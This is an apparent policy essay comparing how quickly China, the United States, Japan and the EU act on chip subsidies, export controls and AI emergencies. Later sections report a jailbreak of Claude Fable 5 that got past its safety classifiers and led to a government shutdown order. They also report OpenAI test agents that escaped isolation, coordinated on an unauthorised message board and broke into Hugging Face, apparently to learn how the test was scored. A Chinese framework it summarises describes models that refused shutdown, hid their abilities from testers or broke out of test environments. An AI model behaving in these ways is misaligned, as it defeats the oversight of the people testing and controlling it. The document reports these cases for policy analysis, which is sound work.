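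Yet an authoritarian government could act quickly when the accident happened in another country. Poland was a one-party state allied with Moscow, but it had no nuclear power plant to defend. Its scientists detected the fallout on 28 April 1986, and the next day the government decided to distribute iodine, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine. Within days, more than ten million Polish children had received a dose.

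## Building a chip industry in China and the United States

Poland could protect its children within days because iodine solution is easy to make, but an advanced chip industry takes many years to build. A country that loses access to foreign chips therefore faces an emergency that lasts for years. China has faced one since 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted sales to it of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The United States has a milder version of the problem, since its companies design most of the world's advanced chips but rely on factories in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade.

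China began large-scale support for its chip industry eight years before the American subsidy law, and by 2024 it had invested about three times the amount in that law. It now makes ordinary chips in huge numbers. But in 2026 its leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

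### From the first plan to the first factory

China's leaders recognised their dependence on foreign chips well before anyone cut them off. In June 2014 the government published a plan for the industry, and about three months later it set up the Big Fund, a national investment fund that buys stakes in chip companies. Made in China 2025, a plan published in May 2015, set targets for ten industries, including chips. The danger became obvious in April 2018, when the US government banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had to halt its main operations within weeks.

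By 2020 the United States had about 12% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, down from 37% in 1990, which worried American politicians. Members of both parties introduced the first CHIPS bill that June. Congress authorised subsidies in a defence law on 1 January 2021 but provided no money. The Senate voted for $52 billion in June 2021, and the House passed its own version in February 2022. By then both bills also covered trade, research and much else, and the chambers tried for months to reconcile them but failed. They then passed a narrower bill, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, 26 months after the first bill was introduced.

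| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| June–September 2014 | Chip plan; first round of the Big Fund, 139 billion yuan | – |
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025 | – |
| October 2019 | Second round, 204 billion yuan | – |
| June 2020 | – | First CHIPS bill |
| August 2020 | New incentives for chip companies | – |
| August 2022 | – | CHIPS Act becomes law |
| October 2022 | – | Export controls on China |
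| December 2023 | – | First provisional award |
| May 2024 | Third round, 344 billion yuan | – |
| September 2024 | – | First binding award |
| Late 2024 | – | First advanced chips from TSMC's Arizona factory |

The figures for China come from *China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). The third round of Chinese funding was about $47.5 billion, almost as much as the whole CHIPS Act.

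Few members of Congress opposed chip subsidies in principle, and the Senate approved them 68 to 32 in 2021. The delay shows that veto players can hold up even a policy they support by demanding something in return. In June 2022, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell threatened to block the bill unless Democrats gave up an unrelated package on climate and drug prices.

China was quick in 2014 but slower after the shock of October 2022, taking nearly 20 months to set up the third round of the fund. The finance ministry contributed only 17% of the capital and is one of 19 investors, including five major banks, according to The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). Chinese chip companies did not have to wait for this money because they were still receiving earlier subsidies, including the tax breaks and other incentives of August 2020 described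 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China therefore gained more from starting early than from any speed in making decisions.

The American government was also slow to spend its money. The first award, a provisional $35 million for a plant that makes chips for fighter jets, came 16 months after the law. The first binding contract took another nine months. Congress exempted many of the subsidised projects from federal environmental review only in October 2024, more than two years after it voted to pay for them. The first advanced factory to open, in Arizona, belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC announced it in May 2020, before there was a bill, so the law can't be the only reason it was built.

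### Export controls without a vote

The export controls of October 2022 needed no new law, because Congress had given the executive broad power over exports in 2018. The Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect partly the same day and fully within two weeks, and it invited public comments only afterwards. Two months earlier, Congress had finished a 26-month argument about subsidies. A democracy can evidently act at once against a rival's industry if its legislature has already delegated the power, but spending money still requires a vote.

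The rule came quickly but left a gap that Nvidia used within about a month. It began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of one of its best chips with connections to other chips slowed enough to fall just under the limit. The department closed the gap in October 2023, about 11 months later. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. In December, President Trump said he would permit exports of the much faster H200.

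This fits the theory of veto players, which predicts that a president can drop a policy as easily as he imposed it when nobody else can block the change. A reversal could greatly increase China's AI computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from an American think tank that favours the controls, calculates that three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

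### Targets met and missed

*Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff study for a commission that advises the US Congress, compares the targets of the Chinese industrial plan of the same name with the results. China broadly met its targets in about half of the sectors examined. Electric cars were among the clearest successes, while chips fell far short.

| Target | Result |
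|---|---|
| 50% of the chips China uses made at home by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| 50% of its chipmaking equipment made at home by 2020 | 16% in late 2024 |
| More than 14% of the world chip market by 2020 | 11% of value added in 2022 |
| 3 million Chinese electric and hybrid cars sold a year by 2025 | 3.5 million in 2021 |
| 80% of the home market for those cars by 2025 | About 91% in 2024 |

Official documents give different targets for chips. A timeline by Tiffert, a historian at the Hoover Institution, gives 40% self-sufficiency by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Estimates of the results also differ, partly depending on whether they count chips designed in China but made in Taiwan as Chinese. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's chip industry association, put the domestic share at 41.4% in 2022 but said that 70% was out of reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*.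 Blaugher and colleagues' measure put China on course for about 30% at the end of 2025.

Blaugher and colleagues think the chip targets rested on unrealistic forecasts. If nobody could have met the targets, missing them is weak evidence of poor performance. China's share of the world's capacity to make older types of chip, which cars, appliances and many weapons use, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Wang (2026) reports in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* that the country's total chip output more than quadrupled, from 109 billion in 2015 to 484 billion in 2025.

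Some of the money was wasted. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) planned to rival TSMC and hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers to run the company. The city government backed the project, and construction began in early 2018. In July 2020 the local district reported that HSMC was short of money and might collapse. The company closed in June 2021 without selling any chips. Lim attributes its shortage of money to malpractice and fraud. Local officials could gain credit by announcing a project that matched Beijing's priorities, which gave them a reason not to examine its finances closely.

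Corruption also reached the Big Fund itself. In 2022 the authorities announced investigations into the fund's head and the former chief executive of the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors charged the former chief executive with bribery in March 2024. The investigations became public eight years after the fund was created, but outsiders can't tell when anyone in the government first had evidence of wrongdoing.

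American officials' caution took time, but it sometimes saved money. They offered the chipmaker Wolfspeed a provisional $750 million in October 2024 and had not signed a final contract when the company filed for bankruptcy in June 2025. They were less fortunate with Intel, which won the largest grant and in February 2025 postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031, at least five years later than originally planned. Under the CHIPS Act, companies receive most grant money as they reach agreed milestones, so a factory that falls behind also receives its money later.

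### A 7-nanometre surprise

In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The number is an industry label for a generation of chips, and chips with smaller numbers fit more transistors into the same space. American officials had thought their export controls would prevent China from making such a chip.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China can't buy them, so SMIC used older machines that need several passes to print the finest patterns. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce a flaw, so although SMIC could make the chip, making it cheaply and in large numbers was harder. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process still fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used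 for Nvidia's newest chips.

Huawei's leading AI chip still relied on foreign parts in 2025. Engineers who took it apart found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large quantities of both, so the export controls had gaps and took years to have their full effect. The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers in one respect, since companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei.

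This comparison does not isolate the effect of regime type. The United States and its allies are withholding machines China needs to build its industry, while the United States can invite TSMC to build a factory in Arizona. A democracy denied those machines would probably struggle as well.

### What the shipbuilding subsidies bought

Shipbuilding is a better measure of how efficiently China spends, because no other country was blocking its progress and economists have data on individual shipyards. In 2006 China made it a national priority to become the world's largest shipbuilder. The economists Panle Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur evaluated the policy in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using data from 1998 to 2014.

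China did not publish most of the subsidies, so the economists had to estimate them. They modelled how shipyards decide to open, expand, build ships or close, and worked out what costs would make the yards' actual decisions profitable. If yards began to behave after 2006 as though their costs had suddenly fallen, and nothing else explained it, the economists counted the fall as a hidden subsidy. They could then remove the subsidies from the model to estimate how the industry would have developed without them.

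China's shipbuilding subsidies came to an estimated 624 billion yuan, or about $91 billion, between 2006 and 2013. They raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, but most of the added output replaced ships that other countries would have built. Each yuan of subsidy added only about 0.18 yuan to the long-run profits of Chinese shipyards.

Most of the money helped new shipyards open, for example through cheap land. *China's Industrial Policy*, an earlier version of the research by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, concludes that these entry subsidies were wasteful because they attracted inefficient yards and left capacity idle. Subsidies for production and investment were easier to justify if the aim was market share. The government could have got more for its money by supporting the most productive yards and spending in slumps, when workers and docks stand idle, instead of in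 booms.

The government corrected the worst part of the policy fairly soon. It recognised that it was supporting too many shipyards, stopped approving new ones in 2009 after orders collapsed in the financial crisis, and later limited its support to a "white list" of selected firms. But officials could not identify the best yards, and Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) found in *Industrial policy* that the list left out the most efficient firms.

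Profit is also a narrow measure of success. Cheaper ships benefited exporters, including Chinese ones, and shipyards can serve a navy. China's navy added 78 warships between 2015 and 2023, while the American navy added 20. A government that wants those ships may accept a return of 18% on its subsidies, although the same subsidies would have bought more if it had directed them better.

### When waste is worth paying for

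If time matters more than money, a government may do better to back many projects at once and accept that most will fail. Suppose each attempt to build a new kind of factory takes three years and has a one-in-five chance of success. A government that tries one at a time will need five attempts and 15 years on average. A government that starts ten at once has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one will work after three years. It pays for ten factories instead of five, so it spends twice as much to save about 12 years. At least seven or eight of the ten would typically fail, and an auditor might call the policy a disaster.

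China's electric cars are the best example. The government began to promote them in 2007, partly because Chinese companies had little hope of catching up with foreign rivals in petrol engines. It gave manufacturers grants, cheap loans and land, and gave buyers rebates and tax exemptions, while cities bought electric buses and taxis. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated the total support between 2009 and 2023 at about $231 billion. Some of it was wasted. In 2016 the finance ministry found that five companies had fraudulently claimed about a billion yuan in subsidies.

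Yet China's electric vehicle industry reached its main targets years early. BYD, its most successful company, sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.3 million in 2024, when Chinese brands had 62% of the world market. Most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries still lose money. In *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, Mischer argues that Beijing seems willing to accept such losses, hoping that one of many competing companies will make a decisive breakthrough.

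The calculation above assumes that projects succeed or fail independently. That was roughly true of electric cars, because hundreds of companies could try different designs and one company's bad battery did not spoil another's. The assumption fails for advanced chips because every factory needs machines from the same few foreign suppliers. Ten Chinese factories without ASML's best machines would all face the same obstacle, so backing ten instead of one adds little to the chance of success. Blaugher and colleagues find a similar pattern across Made in China 2025. China did well where new companies could enter easily and grow large, and it struggled where they needed specialised knowledge that a few foreign firms guarded closely.

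Democracies can also pay for several attempts at once, as the United States did with vaccines in Operation Warp Speed, but they find it harder to keep paying after a public failure. In 2009 and 2010 the American energy department backed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lent $465 million to the carmaker Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and Congress held hearings about it for more than a year. Tesla repaid its loan early, in 2013, but the department made few new loans of this kind over the following decade. Such scrutiny might have stopped HSMC sooner, but it can also deter officials from taking worthwhile risks.

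### TSMC in Kumamoto and Arizona

TSMC built factories in Japan and the United States at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison of the two democracies.

| | Kumamoto, Japan | Arizona, United States |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces the factory | November 2021 | May 2020 |
| Construction begins | April 2022 | April 2021 |
| Government commits its subsidy | June 2022, after 7 months | November 2024, after 54 months |
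| Volume production | December 2024, after 37 months | Late 2024, after about 54 months |
| First chips | 12 to 28 nanometres | 4 nanometres |

Japan's parliament changed the law and approved the funding in December 2021, about six weeks after TSMC's announcement. The government approved a subsidy of up to 476 billion yen six months later. The governing coalition had a majority in both chambers, so it had fewer veto players to satisfy than an American president, who often needs votes from the other party. The gap between Japan and the United States in how long they took to subsidise TSMC was wider than the gap between China and the United States in how long they took over their larger decisions of 2022 to 2024.

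The difference in construction times is smaller and harder to interpret. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, next to an existing Sony chip factory and close to many suppliers. In Arizona, TSMC postponed the start of production in 2023 because it could not find enough skilled workers, and unions objected when it tried to bring technicians from Taiwan. But the Arizona factory also makes 4-nanometre chips, which are far more advanced than Kumamoto's and need more complicated machinery, so it would have taken longer to build in Japan as well.

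The American project has sped up since. The first factory now contributes to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), and the company planned to start installing machines in the second in the last quarter of 2026. In July it raised its total American commitment to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). On 4 December it began work on a fifth factory. It aims to make 3-nanometre chips at the second factory in late 2027, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). TSMC is also preparing to make 3-nanometre chips in Kumamoto, so Japan will no longer have only the older types (Wang, 2026, *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push*).

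### The gap in late 2026

China's contract chipmakers ran their factories at full capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026, mostly selling older types of chip to Chinese customers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, argues that this does not show China is self-sufficient, because it still lacks the best machines for printing and inspecting chips. The government appears to agree that the work is unfinished, since its new five-year plan for electronics puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026).

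Researchers compare AI chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. They divide each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million. Even this comparison overstates Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

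The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's until the end of 2028. In September, Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. But an earlier launch would not by itself give Huawei more memory.

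The same shortage limits China's data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Horinger, one of the country's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site's computing capacity equals that of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. At most two other sites in China seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

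China has plenty of electricity and can clear land quickly. At Huawei's Horinger site, it demolished villages to make room. Even so, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building didn't start running until 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The newest building under construction will probably not open until early 2028. The fastest builder was an American company, Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), which says it set up the first Colossus in 122 days in 2024. It saved time by using an empty factory in Memphis and running gas turbines before it had air pollution permits for them, which led nearby residents to protest.

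## The American order against two Claude models and China's AI emergency planning

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chip exports without a vote in Congress, which had already delegated the power. In June 2026 it used its export powers against AI models. The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

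The American order worked within hours, but the danger that prompted it now looks smaller than officials feared. China has a detailed national plan for AI emergencies, though there is no public case of its government stopping a frontier model.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic thought the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws was too dangerous for general release, so it gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, for defensive work. The public received Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers block requests that might help an attacker. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

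Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. He then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

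Officials tried for about 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that a call at 1 p.m. on 12 June gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. The written order came at 5:21 p.m.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9 June: Fable 5's release | 11 June: Amazon's warning | 2 days |
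| Decide | 11 June: Amazon's warning | 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: the order | About a day |
| Implement | 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | About 10 p.m.: both models offline | Under 5 hours |
| Correct | 13 June: an outside expert publicly disputes the danger | 30 June: the department lifts the controls | 17 days |

As in Wuhan, the result depends on when the government "knew". American security agencies had known since April what this kind of model could do, when Anthropic consulted them about releasing an earlier version to a dozen companies. Anthropic also told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and a source close to the company told Axios that nobody objected. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before the release. Counted from April, the decision took two months, and the government could have settled its doubts before the public had the model.

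### A private letter

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The legal website Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that a letter does not require those departments' agreement and that this one had no interagency review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

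American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is why the order covered foreigners living in America, including those who work for Anthropic.

The letter cited two powers that were poorly suited to the order. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other power, a regulation, covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these powers so broadly.

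It is also unclear whether using a model is an export. A user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was still considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the department control remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department did not yet have that power.

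The government's best argument may be that access can leak the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the rules on foreign nationals inside the United States do not cover the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

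An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until the department tries something similar. An old, broadly worded law let officials act in a day but left companies unsure what the government was allowed to do.

### A false alarm, or a near miss

Anthropic complied but disputed the danger the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as a request to read some code and fix its flaws, and argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak. Before the release, testers from the American and British governments, outside organisations and the company had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would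 unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic published further tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon had reported that Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a computer system ask every day.

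If weaker models could do the same thing, either the danger was small or the order was too narrow, since it left those models online. In defense of the order, one official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, so officials worried about what a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might release. Amazon had found a small gap in only two days, and somebody else might find a large one. But a small gap is weak evidence that a large one exists, particularly when thousands of hours of testing had failed to find one.

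The government had also lost confidence in how Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. That was a reason to tighten access to Mythos, but it does not explain why Fable 5 had to go offline the same day.

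Kessler told Congress that the government based the order on its own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call. The letter did not describe the threat, so outsiders cannot judge that assessment. On the public evidence, the order seems more likely to have been a false alarm than to have prevented a disaster.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the letter let one department sound the alarm alone, which makes false alarms more likely. Several senior officials took part in the talks, but much of their information came from the same Amazon report. People who rely on one source tend to make the same mistake, so including more of them gives little protection against error.

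A false alarm may still be worth risking if the possible harm is great enough. Bessent was worried about attacks on the financial system, and a serious one could do far more harm than a few weeks without a new model. But a less disruptive measure was available. Officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, according to Herrera and Nolan, but they allowed only 90 minutes. With more time, the company could have blocked that technique without withdrawing the models, and by the end of June it had trained a classifier that blocked it.

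### Lifting the controls

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by 14 June, but talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

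This was quicker than the 45 days England took to begin its second lockdown after scientists recommended one. As with the chip controls, nobody else had to agree to the reversal. Anthropic could also criticize the decision publicly. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, and more than 100 security researchers objected to the ban, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

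The department did not admit a mistake. In its letter of 30 June, it cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases models, and it reserved the right to bring the controls back. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

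The procedure that produced the order remains in place. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement that lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. After the order against Anthropic's models, few companies are likely to treat this arrangement as optional. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has ways to restrict models if they do not follow it. Later in June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

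Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Under an open rule, every developer would know what it must do, and outsiders could point out errors before the government acts. A letter is faster, but outsiders can object only after the government has acted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

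OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state sued about four months after the attack, whereas the federal government had taken a day to act on a jailbreak that apparently harmed nobody.

The June order was more urgent than a lawsuit, however, because it was meant to prevent harm. A lawsuit assigns responsibility for harm that has already happened and needs evidence that will stand up in court. METR's investigation came out within weeks and is the better measure of how soon outsiders could learn what had gone wrong. It depended on OpenAI's cooperation, so a less willing company might have kept the public waiting much longer.

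The break-in also showed that strict safeguards can hinder an emergency response, since a classifier that cannot distinguish investigators from attackers slows both. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

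### How long AI laws take

The ordinary way to control AI is to pass a law, which can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both had to agree to it, and it entered into force in August 2024. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so legislators added them during the negotiations.

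| Rules | First draft | Duties apply | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 (planned) | 6½ to 7 years |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | Over 4 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 22 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| China's labelling rules for AI content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
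| China's generative AI rules | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

Most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed were not ready, so the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The institutions had taken more than three years to pass the law but changed it in eight months, so a fixed deadline can make veto players act faster.

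The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such deadlines could shorten the time to detect the next emergency, even though the law took years.

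The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the states have legislated first. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 took a year from its first draft, but the governor had already vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. New York's similar law allows 72 hours for reports.

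In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic was circulating a federal bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill before Congress, and neither had become law by early December. Under Anthropic's bill, a court would provide a second review of the government's decision, and it would probably have rejected the June order on the evidence now public. American judges can grant temporary orders within a day, so this review need not take long.

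### China's four months in 2023

China regulated chatbots much sooner. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It took public comments for a month and issued the final rules with six other agencies on 13 July. They took effect on 15 August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public at the end of August, after getting approval.

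The agencies also corrected the draft, which would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. No developer of a large model could do that. The final rules require companies to take effective measures to improve the data, and exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. Chinese companies and lawyers could criticise the technical details without questioning the party's right to control information.

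This does not show that China always legislates quickly. The 2023 rules are administrative measures, which agencies can issue without the national legislature. The cabinet announced in 2023 that it was preparing a general AI law. More than three years later, China still has none, and in August 2026 a senior official told a United Nations meeting that the country was speeding up research into broader legislation. The national legislature does not normally block what the party's leaders want, so the delay is probably deliberate. Officials may prefer interim rules that they can easily change while the technology is developing.

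Both countries took administrative action quickly but have been slow to pass general AI laws. Comparing a Chinese regulation with a European law makes the difference in speed between regimes look larger than it is.

### Planning for an AI emergency

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. Two months earlier, a new national emergency plan had listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are considering catastrophes as well as faulty software.

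China's Emergency Response Law divides the country's general emergency system into four phases. In September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, applied those phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

- In prevention and preparedness, a company writes its response plan and invests in safeguards before anything goes wrong.
- In monitoring and early warning, it watches the model continuously, if possible with automatic checks of what users ask and what the model answers.
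- In response and rescue, it acts quickly to contain the incident.
- In recovery and reconstruction, it examines how well it responded and changes its plans.

These phases correspond roughly to detecting, implementing and correcting, so a plan like this could save time at several points. But the Emergency Response Law dates from 2007 and was in force when COVID-19 began in Wuhan. There was a plan for early warning then too, and it failed because local officials withheld bad news. An AI company has a similar reason to keep quiet about a dangerous fault in its own product. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have slightly less reason to hide one.

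TC260 also publishes a broader document on AI risks and updates it every September. The first version appeared on 9 September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces it in English. That version raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the danger of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

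National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC published the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, on 14 September 2026. This version pays more attention to agents. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier, although the document names no company. The framework also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

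### What binds companies and what does not

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules: registration and assessment before release | August 2023 | Binding |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Binding |
| Rules on humanlike AI services | July 2026 | Binding |
| Security tests covering 31 risks | April 2025 | Recommended standard |
| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | Guidance |
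| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance |

China's binding rules mostly concern what AI produces and how companies treat users, while the documents that discuss catastrophes are guidance. Pre-release tests check for problems such as forbidden content and discrimination. A draft from February 2024 had told developers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies test for such abilities and decide in advance what they will do if a model has them.

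Guidance can still influence companies in China. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators can judge companies against the framework, according to a Chinese news site's text of the interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that depends on the regulator's approval has good reason to follow its advice. But voluntary promises have produced little evidence that outsiders can check. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk tests. Western companies have broken promises too. Of the 20 companies that pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories.

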